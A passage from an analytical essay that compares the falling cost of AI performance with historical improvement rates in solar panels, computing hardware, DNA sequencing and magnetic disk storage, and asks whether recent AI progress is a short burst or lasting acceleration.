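where C is capability, F is the computing power used in training, k is how much capability rises with computing power and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less computing power for the same capability. With the central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, that is a factor of about 6 per year.

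The plausible range is wide, from 1 to 50, mainly because k is so uncertain. To separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that differed in size but used the same methods. They had three such groups of four models each, all from Meta's Llama series. Llama 2 gives k = 0.20 and a factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. A small change in k changes the factor a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

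The central estimate is high by historical standards. The OpenAI paper *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of 1.7 per year. The paper also cites a 2013 survey by Katja Grace of fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation, where better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

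Algorithms seem to contribute more than hardware to today's decline in the price of a fixed AI performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues assume a slightly smaller hardware gain, and after removing it from the price decline for open models, they are left with a factor of about 3 per year for algorithms. Using Epoch AI's figure gives nearly the same answer (4.6/1.49 ≈ 3.1). This is well within the range of Ho and colleagues, but that is only loose confirmation because they measured the computing power used to train a model, not to run it.

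Experience with production would explain much less of the decline. If AI followed Wright's law, with the price falling 20% each time total output doubled, and total output grew tenfold a year, the price would only halve each year. For the price to fall fivefold a year, output would have to grow about 150-fold a year. The comparison is imperfect, since Wright studied repeated production of one design, whereas AI gets cheaper mostly through new designs.

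### How much of the gap is real

AI prices could fall without any improvement in the technology if companies accept lower profits or use investors' money to sell below cost. But a company can give up its margin only once. Suppose 80% of the price was profit at first, and three years later companies charge half of what it costs them to run the models. That change alone would cut prices tenfold. If prices fell 1,000-fold over the three years, running costs must still have fallen 100-fold, or by a factor of 4.6 per year. If the same change in margins happened within a single year, it could account for an entire tenfold fall in prices that year.

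Any company with suitable chips can offer open models, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of running them. The price of a given score on the science benchmark fell by a factor of 4.6 a year for open models and 5.3 for all models. In mathematics, the factors were 4.7 and 11.7, so falling margins may explain a good part of the faster decline there. The open-model figures are probably the better guide to technical progress, but they cover only the best-value models. When all open models are included, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, and it may not have fallen at all.

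The price of a fixed performance is a less useful measure for AI than for solar power, because a watt is as useful today as in 1976, but few people still want a model that performs like GPT-3. Buyers move on to better models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-setting model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. When they held the cost of running the test constant, progress on the science benchmark was about half as fast. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found no clear downward trend in the token prices of flagship models, while those of economy models halved every 1.1 years.

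Someone with a task that a 2023 model could already do, such as sorting customer emails, can now get it done for far less money. But the falling price of old performance overstates how much more AI users get for their money. The same is true to some extent of computers, since hardly anyone wants a new machine that is only as fast as one from 1990.

Solar power's price never fell as fast as AI's, even when solar power was new. Its early years matter here because young technologies often improve quickly and the first seller of a new capability can charge a great deal for it, so it might seem unfair to compare AI's first few years on the market with four decades of solar power. Our World in Data gives a solar price of $1,865 per watt in 1956 and $106 in 1976. The price therefore fell by a factor of only 1.15 per year, almost the same rate as in the decades that followed.

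The short record matters more for forecasting prices. In the simplest version of Farmer and Lafond's model, the logarithm of the price falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. The variance of the forecast error is then K²(τ + τ²/n), where K is the typical size of the shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and n is the number of years of data. For a ten-year forecast, the typical error with 3 years of data is nearly twice as large as with 43 years, even if the shocks are the same size. Because this error is in the logarithm of the price, the range of plausible prices widens by much more than that.

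The short record also makes it hard to say whether AI's price decline has accelerated. When Epoch AI used only data from January 2024 onwards, the median decline rose from a factor of 50 per year to a factor of 200, which suggested acceleration. But Gundlach and colleagues found much slower declines over a period that began only a few months later, and Zhu's index shows no fall between January and July 2026. The three studies measure different things, so they don't prove that the decline has slowed, but they give little support to the idea that it is still accelerating.

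Even after these corrections, the lowest price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster than the price of solar power and most other technologies. At a factor of 4.6 per year, it halves every five to six months, compared with about every five years for solar modules. Even the low ends of the intervals for best-value open models, 2.2 in science and 1.9 in mathematics, are well above the usual range. But no one has shown that AI in general gets cheaper this fast. Zhu's central estimate is a factor of only 1.7 per year, and the evidence on programming is too thin to rule out no decline. Factors of 50 or more are not supported as sustained rates, because they depend on short periods and on prices per token. Epoch AI's claim that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly still needs to be tested against computing and DNA sequencing, which are harder comparisons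 than solar panels.

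## Computing hardware

Computers set a much higher bar for AI than solar panels do. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. A million computations, as Nordhaus defines them, took a clerk with pencil and paper about 278 hours and cost roughly $460 in 2006 prices. By 2006, a computer could do them for less than a ten-billionth of a dollar. Electricity, which people often compare with computing, became cheaper relative to wages by a factor of only 1.06 per year in its first half-century, compared with 1.6 per year for computing over the six decades after the Second World War.

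### Rates before and after 1945

Nearly all of this improvement came after 1945. The table shows how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell, with Nordhaus's logarithmic rates converted into yearly factors.

| Period | Yearly factor | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 to 1945 | 1.01 | No clear decline |
| 1945 to 1955 | 1.57 | 18 months |
| 1955 to 1965 | 1.53 | 20 months |
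| 1965 to 1975 | 1.44 | 23 months |
| 1975 to 1985 | 1.24 | 39 months |
| 1985 to 1995 | 2.10 | 11 months |
| 1995 to 2006 | 1.84 | 14 months |

Computing prices fell fastest over about a decade, by a factor of 2.1 per year. By most estimates, AI prices have recently fallen faster. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on their science benchmark fell by a factor of 5.3 per year for best-value models and 3.8 for all models. The figure for all models is the fairer comparison, because Nordhaus fitted his trend to all kinds of machines, not just the cheapest. But Zhu's estimate for AI, 1.7 per year, is below the rate in computing's best decade. Epoch AI claims that AI is getting cheaper faster than any earlier technology. Compared with computing, that holds for the cheapest way to reach a given score, but it's doubtful for AI prices in general. The AI estimates also cover less than two years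 each.

Computing accelerated, but not steadily. The pace of improvement jumped in the mid-1940s, declined for three decades, and then more than tripled. Nordhaus couldn't find the cause of the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. The size of the later speed-up depends on the baseline. The rate from 1985 to 1995 was 3.4 times the rate in the decade before, but only 1.6 times the rate from 1945 to 1955. The rate after 1980 was 1.7 times the rate from 1945 to 1980, close to METR's speed-up factor of 1.9 for Anthropic.

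The figures before 1945 are rough. Nordhaus considered both price and performance reasonably reliable for only 12 early technologies, and published estimates of the same machine's performance sometimes differ by a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over 95 years, would change the yearly rate by only about one percentage point, far too little to explain the break. Using a statistical test, he dated the break to 1944, though he couldn't rule out neighbouring years.

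No single test covers the whole period, which is potentially a worse problem. Nordhaus used addition speed for the early machines, formulas that combine speed and memory for the mid-century ones, and sets of modern programs for the latest. Errors could have built up each time he linked one measure to the next. To check this, a colleague had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. It was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, while the linked index estimated 410 billion. The index's estimate of total improvement is therefore about right, at least for arithmetic, although the split between decades could still be off. AI indices can't be checked this way, because no task is both hard enough to test today's models and easy enough for GPT-2.

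Speed at arithmetic overstates how much better computers became for their users. On WorldBench, a test based on everyday programs, performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.68 per year from 1992 to 2002, compared with 1.86 on Nordhaus's index. Official price indices fell much more slowly than his, partly because a computer has many parts besides its processor. The processor accounted for $218 of the $809 cost of a Dell computer in late 2005.

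### From gears to shrinking transistors

A mechanical calculator can work only as fast as its wheels turn. Electromechanical machines added motors, and relay machines used switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, but both still had to move pieces of metal. Vacuum tubes switch a current without moving parts. According to Nordhaus, the typical machine performed 0.75 steps per second in 1900 to 1939 and 25,000 in the 1940s, a 33,000-fold increase in a few years. The next 72,000-fold increase took until the early 2000s.

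The cost of a computation fell only about 3.6-fold between the same two periods, because the first electronic machines were very expensive. But electronic computers had the advantage that they could keep getting better and cheaper for a long time. Transistors, which do a valve's job in a small piece of solid material, entered computers in the 1950s. Integrated circuits then put many transistors on one chip, and from 1971 microprocessors put a computer's whole central processing unit on a single chip.

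*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), a blog post by the investor Steve Jurvetson, describes each of these technologies as following an S-shaped curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. On this view, the long trend continues only because a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. This describes the early decades well but doesn't explain the fastest one, because the speed-up after 1985 came from improving a technology that was already in place. Microprocessors had existed since 1971, and computers still used the basic design of 1946, in which the program sits in memory alongside the data.

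Most of that improvement came from making transistors smaller. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a given area of chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium 4, released in 2000, had 42 million. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* puts the growth at a logarithmic rate of 34% a year, or a doubling about every two years.

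Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of only 1.41 per year, well short of 2.1. Smaller transistors also switched faster, and for decades they did so without making chips hotter. If engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, four times as many fit on the same area, each switches twice as fast, and each uses a quarter of the power. Under this relationship, called Dennard scaling, the chip can do eight times as many operations per second with the same total power.

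### Testing for a rising rate

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether the rate of improvement had really been rising or had been constant with some noise. They studied six measures, covering the speed of computation, the storage of data and its transmission, each with and without cost. Five of the series began in the nineteenth century, and all included only record-setting technologies. Their main formula was

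y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and α, β and λ are fitted parameters. As λ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary exponential e^(α+βt), so a constant rate is a special case of the formula. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years with each year that passes. With λ = −0.1, for example, it would shrink by 25 days a year, and a doubling time of seven years would reach zero after about a century.

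Nagy and colleagues then tested whether λ could be zero. They allowed the errors of neighbouring records to be correlated, because a record above the trend usually has neighbours above it too, and treating such records as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. Even so, λ was significantly below zero for all six measures, so they rejected the constant rate.

It was much harder to say what should replace it. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two exponentials joined at a break, and a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. They compared the curves with a score called the BIC:

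BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L),

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is how probable the curve makes the data. A lower score is better, and the first term penalises curves with more parameters. The curve with one break beat the main formula on five of the six measures, and the double exponential lost to it on four. The differences were too small to settle the matter, although the curves give wildly different forecasts.

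Nagy and colleagues measured how well their curves fitted data they had already used. Epoch AI faced the same choice for AI, between one break and a continuing rise, but tested its curves on later data. Nagy and colleagues' data also start in the nineteenth century, which makes a constant rate easy to reject. Decades of almost no progress followed by decades of rapid progress can't lie on one exponential, even if the pace never rose again after 1945. The result is good evidence that computing accelerated at some point, but weak evidence that it accelerated continuously. The data come from a collection published in 2006, so they largely miss the slowdown that followed.

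### Why computers that design chips did not cause an explosion

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers. People could lay out 2,300 transistors largely by hand, but not 42 million, so software places the parts, connects them and simulates the circuit before a factory makes it. *Transcending Moore's Law* also mentions the software that controls manufacturing. Each generation of computers therefore helped produce the next, much as AI now helps produce better AI.

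This feedback was probably essential for keeping Moore's law going, but it didn't remove the need for more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. These figures are based on how many researchers the industry's research spending could have hired, not a count of actual people. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment by the wages of highly skilled workers.

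Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. The increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each firm's research counts as relevant. Intel's research effort rose 347-fold, but this is a poor guide to the industry because Intel was tiny in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the total. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that Moore's law never slowed down. If it did, each doubling has become even harder than they estimate.

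Returns to chip research were high enough that the growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't explain why progress didn't explode. Research effort grew about 6.8% a year and chip density 35% a year, both as logarithmic rates, so each doubling of research effort brought about five doublings of density. By the same measure, automated AI research would explode if returns were above one, and Forethought's best guess for AI software is one to four.

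Chips couldn't do most of the research needed to improve them. The cost of a computation fell roughly 50-million-fold between 1971 and 2006, by Nordhaus's figures. If cheap computing could have replaced engineers, the industry would have had far more than 18 times its original research effort without hiring anyone. Instead, computers took over calculation and drawing, while people still had to find new materials, develop manufacturing methods and decide what to build. Progress depended on how fast companies could pay for more researchers and better factories. Factories also became a large expense. Nagy and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of a chip plant doubled every three years.

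Computing hardware shows that a technology can speed up its own development for decades, with high returns to research, and still improve at a fairly steady pace. This doesn't refute the forecasts of an intelligence explosion, because they assume that AI will replace the researchers as well as their tools.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* disputes that chip research has become harder at all. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which make chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors to a given area as the first did, so we should expect it to take more people. By this count, a researcher today adds more than a million times as many transistors as one did then. Counting doublings and counting transistors are both correct, and the choice between them is another case of the problem of the vertical axis. The number of researchers per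 doubling is still the right measure for explaining why growth was exponential and not faster.

### The slowdown after 2005 and the rise of AI chips

Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. Transistors had become so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer run them all faster without overheating the chip. Typical processor speeds had risen tenfold between the 1990s and the period from 2000 to 2006. A typical desktop processor in late 2005 ran at about 3 GHz, and the fastest ones today reach only about twice that.

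Chip makers responded by designing chips that do more calculations at the same time. This helps only with work that can be divided into many independent parts. Much of AI's work can be, since running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which were designed for video games, suit this work well. In 2017 Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, began adding units that multiply small grids directly. The first version of these units did 64 multiplications and additions per clock cycle.

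*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of each year's best Nvidia data-centre chip grew 69% a year between 2007 and 2025 for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a fairly low precision that is good enough for most AI work. But the price of these chips also rose 23% a year, so performance per dollar grew only about 37% a year (1.687/1.227 ≈ 1.37), before adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI's figure for AI chips since 2023 is higher, at 49% a year.

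Growing 49% a year, performance per dollar doubles every 21 months. That is about as fast as in the 1950s and 1960s, but only about half the pace of 1985 to 1995. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus included running costs, while many GPU estimates cover only the purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for example, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Including running costs would probably not make the trend much worse, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that performance per watt grew 55% a year, faster than performance per dollar.

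Much of the gain also came from specialising the chips for AI. Their memory capacity per dollar grew less than 6% a year, and so did the speed at which they read that memory. Performance on 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific simulations need, peaked in 2022 and then fell because Nvidia used the space on the chip for AI. So even the rate of improvement in AI chips overstates progress in computing hardware in general.

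"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives a much faster rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* lists it as a doubling of speed, not speed per dollar, every 1.08 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it measures older chips on 16-bit numbers and newer ones on numbers as short as 4 bits. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. This can be a benefit if the AI model still works as well, but developers can't halve the length many more times once it is down to 4 bits.

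### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the history of computing as part of a general law of accelerating returns. He argues that people use each generation of technology to create the next, so the rate of progress itself keeps rising, and that a new technology arrives whenever an old one runs out. The double exponential that Nagy and colleagues tested is his. In 2005 he gave it these numbers:

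log₁₀(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is the number of computations per second that $1,000 buys. By this formula, one cent will buy the computing power of a human brain around 2037, if a brain does 10¹⁶ computations per second.

The formula also implies an annual improvement factor of 1.37 in 1950, 1.78 in 2000 and 2.2 in 2026. The value for 2000 is close to Nordhaus's 1.84 for the surrounding decade, so in 2005 the curve seemed to describe the recent past reasonably well. It has fit poorly since then. Even AI chips, which attract the most money in the industry, improve at only about half the pace the formula predicts for today.

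Some of the evidence for the law also shows only that performance is rising, which does not require a rising growth rate. A speaker in the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) said that it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that engineers now added another million every day. Steady exponential growth can also produce daily gains that large. If performance doubles every year, $1,000 buys 512 million instructions per second nine years after it bought the first million, and by then the gain is already about a million a day.

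The best defence of Kurzweil is that improvement has moved from hardware to software, and that better algorithms could be described as the next technology in his series. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability now falls about sixfold a year. Combined with progress in chips, this gives a much higher rate of improvement than Kurzweil's formula predicts. But his formula is about the price of computation, which better algorithms don't reduce. His law also becomes hard to test if faster progress on one measure can always excuse a slowdown on another.

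The inference from computing to technology in general is weaker still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* describes exponential trends as surprisingly common. It also quotes the claim that nearly all of medicine has become an information technology and is "therefore on an exponential trajectory". Hospitals and drug companies have benefited from cheaper computers, but Bloom and colleagues find that life expectancy at birth in the United States has risen roughly linearly since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade.

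## DNA sequencing and disk storage

DNA sequencing, a tool of medical research, improved much faster than computers, though only for a few years. Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical units, or bases, in DNA, and a human genome contains about 3 billion of them. From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing at the laboratories it funded. The yearly factors below come from its figures, as printed by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

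| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly factor | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 1.5 | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5.5 | 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 to $525 | 1.3 | 33 months |

The burst had a speed-up factor of 4 and was strongest in its first year, when the cost of sequencing a genome fell 21-fold. If the cost had followed Moore's law since 2001, it would have been 384 times the actual figure in October 2011, but only 149 times in May 2022. Since the burst ended, the cost has therefore fallen more slowly than Moore's law would predict.

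NHGRI estimated the cost of a human genome from the cost of raw data instead of adding up the bills for actual genomes. Its laboratories spent much of this period on other species, such as the chimpanzee and the honeybee. As Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, NHGRI multiplied the cost of reading a million bases by 3,000, for the size of the genome, and by the coverage, which is the average number of times a machine has to read each base. Older machines read pieces of 500 to 600 bases and needed 6-fold coverage. At $397 per million bases in October 2007, the estimated cost of a genome was 397 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.1 million. Most newer machines read pieces of only 75 to 150 bases and needed 30-fold coverage. The cost of raw data fell by a factor of about 8 per year during the burst, but each genome needed five times as much data.

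The series makes the burst look more sudden than it was. The first of the new machines came out in 2005, but NHGRI left them out of the curve until January 2008, so earlier improvements show up all at once. Measuring from October 2005 to October 2011 gives a more cautious figure, with the cost falling by a factor of 3.5 per year. The product also changed, because the figures since 2008 assume there is a finished human genome to compare the new data with, as NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains. NHGRI estimates that the first one cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

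Even the cautious figure for sequencing casts doubt on Epoch AI's claim that AI prices have fallen faster than any other technology's, since it is close to the factor of 3.8 that Gundlach and colleagues found for all AI models on their science benchmark. Sequencing also kept up its pace for at least four years, more than twice as long as their data cover. AI is clearly ahead only on higher estimates, such as Epoch AI's factor of 13.

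### Why sequencing suddenly became cheap

Neither generation of machines could read a human chromosome from end to end. Laboratories break the DNA into pieces, read each piece, and use a computer to work out how the pieces fit together. The old and new machines differed mainly in how many pieces they could read at once.

The British biochemist Frederick Sanger introduced the older method in 1977. In its automated form, an enzyme makes many copies of one piece of DNA from a mixture that includes a few altered bases, which stop the copying wherever they land. This produces copies of every possible length, each with a dye at its end that shows which of the four bases came last. An electric field pulls the copies through a thin tube of gel, the shortest ones fastest, and a detector reads the colours as they come out. Each piece needs its own reaction and run through a tube, so reading twice as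 many pieces takes about twice as much material, labour and machine time.

Parallel sequencing spreads millions of pieces of DNA over a glass surface called a flow cell. Illumina's machines first copy each piece in place to form a cluster bright enough to photograph. The machine then washes dyed bases over the surface, and each cluster takes up only the next base in its sequence. A laser lights up the surface, and a camera records the colour of each cluster. The machine then removes the dyes and repeats the process, reading one more base of every piece in each round.

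A round costs only slightly more when there are more clusters, so fitting twice as many onto the same surface nearly halves the cost per base. Engineers can repeat this until the clusters are too close for the camera to separate. The Sanger method had no equivalent. The early parallel machines also stopped after few rounds, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio list successive settings of 35, 45, 50, 75 and 100 rounds. More rounds produced longer reads, which multiplied the gains from denser clusters.

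Short pieces would have been much less useful ten years earlier. Many stretches of the genome resemble each other, so it is hard to assemble the genome from pieces of 100 bases, but fairly easy to match such pieces to one already assembled. The Human Genome Project, an international effort, had assembled the first human genome with the old method at great expense, finishing in 2003.

Higher spending doesn't explain the burst. NHGRI's sequencing budget fell from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, while the total output of its laboratories grew roughly 870-fold. Experience with production doesn't fully explain it either. For each doubling of that total, the cost per million bases fell by about 40% before the burst, 58% during it and 40% after it. These percentages are rough because they exclude other laboratories' output, but they suggest that the new method did more than speed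 up the usual gains from experience.

### The slowdown and prices in 2026

From October 2011 to April 2015, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of only 1.2 per year. It then fell by a factor of three in three months, when Illumina's HiSeq X Ten came into use. The chemistry had barely changed, and the gain came from running many machines in parallel. From October 2015 to May 2022, the cost fell by a factor of 1.14 per year, the same rate as for solar panels.

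One likely reason for the slowdown is that denser clusters do little to reduce the cost of labour or of preparing samples, which make up a larger share of the total as reading the DNA gets cheaper. Another is weak competition. Illumina's machines soon dominated, and at the start of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting figures on the two rival systems. When a new company, Ultima Genomics, announced a $100 genome in 2022, Illumina quickly responded with a machine for $200 genomes, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The $100 genome* (2023). This suggests that costs could have fallen faster with more rivals.

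Competition hasn't brought back the old pace, though. Illumina (2025) puts the price of a genome at $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in August 2025, a fall by a factor of 1.17 per year. Ultima's claimed price fell to $80 in 2025, according to Biocompare, and Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a $60 genome in October, a fall by a factor of about 1.1 per year since 2022. That $60 isn't comparable with NHGRI's $525, so the gap between them doesn't show that a new burst has begun. NHGRI's figure includes labour, equipment and overheads, while sellers' headline prices typically leave out sample preparation, data storage and interpretation, according to *Next-Generation Sequencing in Infectious-Disease Diagnostics*.

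A different method might still start another rapid fall in sequencing costs. In June, Roche launched a machine that converts DNA into larger molecules, which are easier to tell apart, and reads them with millions of tiny pores on a reusable chip (Roche, 2026). Roche promises better cost efficiency, but laboratories have had little time to measure any savings.

### What cheaper sequencing changed in medicine

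Cheap sequencing has greatly sped up the search for the genetic causes of disease. In 2010 researchers showed that they could find the faulty gene behind an inherited disorder by comparing a few patients with unaffected people, using only the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. A few patients are enough because nearly all of them carry the fault and almost none of their healthy relatives do. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand credit tumour sequencing with the discovery of nearly 300 genes that drive cancer, and doctors increasingly use a tumour's sequence to choose drugs. The UK's National Health Service has begun a pilot to sequence the genomes of 100,000 newborns and look for more than 200 treatable conditions, according to Labiotech's *The past, present, and future of genome sequencing*.

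Common illnesses such as heart disease and type 2 diabetes have been much harder. Dozens or hundreds of genetic variants contribute to each, most have a weak effect, and most lie outside the genes, so it is difficult to tell which ones matter and what they do. Cheap sequencing makes the necessary studies possible. Two US programmes aim to sequence a combined 300,000 whole genomes, which would have cost about $2 trillion at October 2007 prices. But it takes much more work to get from a list of variants associated with a disease to a treatment, and cheaper sequencing doesn't make clinical trials much shorter.

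Even the test itself is still expensive for hospitals. *Next-Generation Sequencing in Infectious-Disease Diagnostics* cites an estimate of $3,400 for a clinical genome, including data processing and the specialists who interpret the result. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, a review of detailed cost studies, found costs between £2,100 and £4,400. If sequencing accounts for $200 of a $3,400 test, making the sequencing free would save 6%. Interpretation may get cheaper too, since Human Longevity (2026) sells a genome with an AI-generated report for $599, though a consumer report isn't a hospital diagnosis.

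### Magnetic disks

Progress in disk storage accelerated in stages. The usual measure is areal density, the number of bits stored per square inch of disk. The first disk drive, which IBM introduced in 1956, stored 2,000 bits per square inch.

| Period | Yearly factor for areal density |
|---|---|
| 1956 to 1971 | 1.5 |
| 1971 to 1991 | about 1.25 |
| 1991 to 1997 | about 1.6 |
| 1997 to 2002 | about 2 |
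| Late 2000s | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Eight years to the mid-2010s | 1.14 |
| Around 2021 | little above 1 |

The first rate comes from the Computer History Museum and the next three from Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware applies its 25% a year to the whole period before the early 1990s, which can't be right for the first 15 years but fits the next 20. Grochowski (2003), writing at IBM, put total growth since 1956 at 35-million-fold, which leaves about 25% a year for 1971 to 1991 after accounting for growth in the other periods. He also confirmed that density was doubling every year when he wrote.

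A disk stores each bit in a small magnetised patch. Early drives read the bit with a coil, in which the passing patch induced a weak current. Smaller patches have weaker fields, so the signal eventually became too faint to read as patches shrank. The magnetoresistive head, which arrived in 1991, contains a thin strip of metal whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field. The drive sends its own current through the strip and measures the change, which gives a much stronger signal from a small patch. The giant magnetoresistive head of 1997 uses a stack of extremely thin layers. Its resistance changes even more, because current passes more easily when the magnetic layers point the same way than when they point in opposite directions. The stronger signals let manufacturers fit more bits on each track and more tracks on a disk.

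They were soon approaching a physical limit. Each patch consists of many magnetic grains, and smaller patches need smaller grains to keep the signal clean. But heat constantly jostles a grain's magnetisation and can flip it. The average time before that happens is roughly

τ = τ₀ · e^(KV/kT),

where V is the grain's volume, K is how strongly the material resists flipping, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and τ₀ is about a billionth of a second. If KV/kT is 60, a grain keeps its state for about 3.6 billion years. With half the volume, it loses it in about three hours.

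Engineers can choose a material with a higher K, but the write head then has trouble magnetising it. In the 2000s they postponed the problem by magnetising the grains at right angles to the surface instead of along it. According to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, this raised the density limit from around 100 billion bits per square inch to around a trillion. Density kept growing by 30 to 40% a year for a while, but Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn's *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* found that it grew only 14% a year over eight years, and that growth was slowing. By 2021 density had stayed near 1.1 trillion for several years, Tom's Hardware reported. The newest drives warm each spot with a laser to write on more resistant material, and Seagate now fits over 4 terabytes on one disk this way.

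Disks also show the danger of extrapolating from a burst of rapid growth. In 2005 *Scientific American* published an article called "Kryder's Law", after Seagate's chief technology officer. According to The Register (2014), the law held that density would more than double every two years. Even doubling every two years from 2005's 100 billion bits per square inch would have given about 26 trillion by 2021, over 20 times the actual figure. The 50-million-fold growth over the 49 years up to 2005 averages a factor of 1.44 per year, almost exactly what chips achieve if their density doubles every two years, although The Register calls it fantastically faster than Moore's law.

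### How a backlog runs out

In both technologies, one component had been holding back the rest. Better cameras didn't help sequencing while every piece of DNA needed its own tube, and disk heads couldn't read finer tracks. Once a new method removed the obstacle in each case, engineers had a backlog of fairly easy improvements to make, and progress was fast until they had made most of them.

A burst of improvement can fade from its first year onwards without any physical limit being near. Suppose a new method could eventually make something about 1,000 times better, which is ten doublings, and engineers achieve half of the remaining doublings each year. They get five doublings in the first year, then 2.5, then 1.25, so the yearly improvement falls from 32-fold to 5.7-fold to 2.4-fold. The cost of sequencing fell 21-fold, 4.9-fold and 2.4-fold in the first three years of its burst. The match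 is partly luck, given how NHGRI accounted for the new machines, and in the fourth year the cost fell 3.8-fold, compared with 1.5-fold in the model.

With disks, by contrast, engineers kept introducing new heads and coatings before they had used up the previous backlog of improvements. Density grew faster in the late 1990s than in the early 1990s, and the fast period lasted about 11 years. Using up a backlog therefore ends a burst of progress only if nobody finds another method in time.

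### Do reasoning models fit the pattern?

The faster pace of AI since 2024 could well be a burst of this kind. Before reasoning models, developers had language models that had learned a great deal of mathematics and programming from text but applied it unreliably, and they had plenty of problems with answers that a computer could check. Reinforcement learning used both to produce rapid gains, much as parallel sequencing made use of a genome sequence that already existed. Reinforcement learning also began as a small share of training compute, so the first large increases in it added little to the total.

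The timing fits less well. AI progress seems to have sped up some months before the first reasoning models, so they can't be the whole cause. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index then rose steadily until at least mid-2026, with no sign of the early slowdown seen in sequencing. That may only mean that AI is more like disks. Two years is too short to tell, since sequencing's burst lasted four years and the fast period for disks lasted 11.

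A more important difference is that AI can help to find the next method of improving AI. A cheap genome doesn't help anyone build a better sequencing machine, and a dense disk does little to help design a denser one. If METR is right that AI labour already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, progress could stay fast after the easy gains from reinforcement learning run out. But computers helped to design better computers for decades, and progress in computing still slowed.

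The two explanations lead to different predictions. If AI is working through a backlog, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of developers' computing power, and it should slow first in mathematics and programming, where they have used it most. If AI's own contribution to research is the main cause, progress in those fields should continue at the same pace or speed up, because AI also helps researchers most there. The histories of sequencing and disk storage can't show which explanation is more likely, since both technologies are in this comparison because they slowed down.

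## Explosives and aircraft speed

DNA sequencing became 21 times cheaper in its best year, but a technology can improve by more than that in a single step. The atomic bomb is the best-known example. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such steps, which it calls discontinuities, to learn whether AI might make one. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

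### Turning a jump into years

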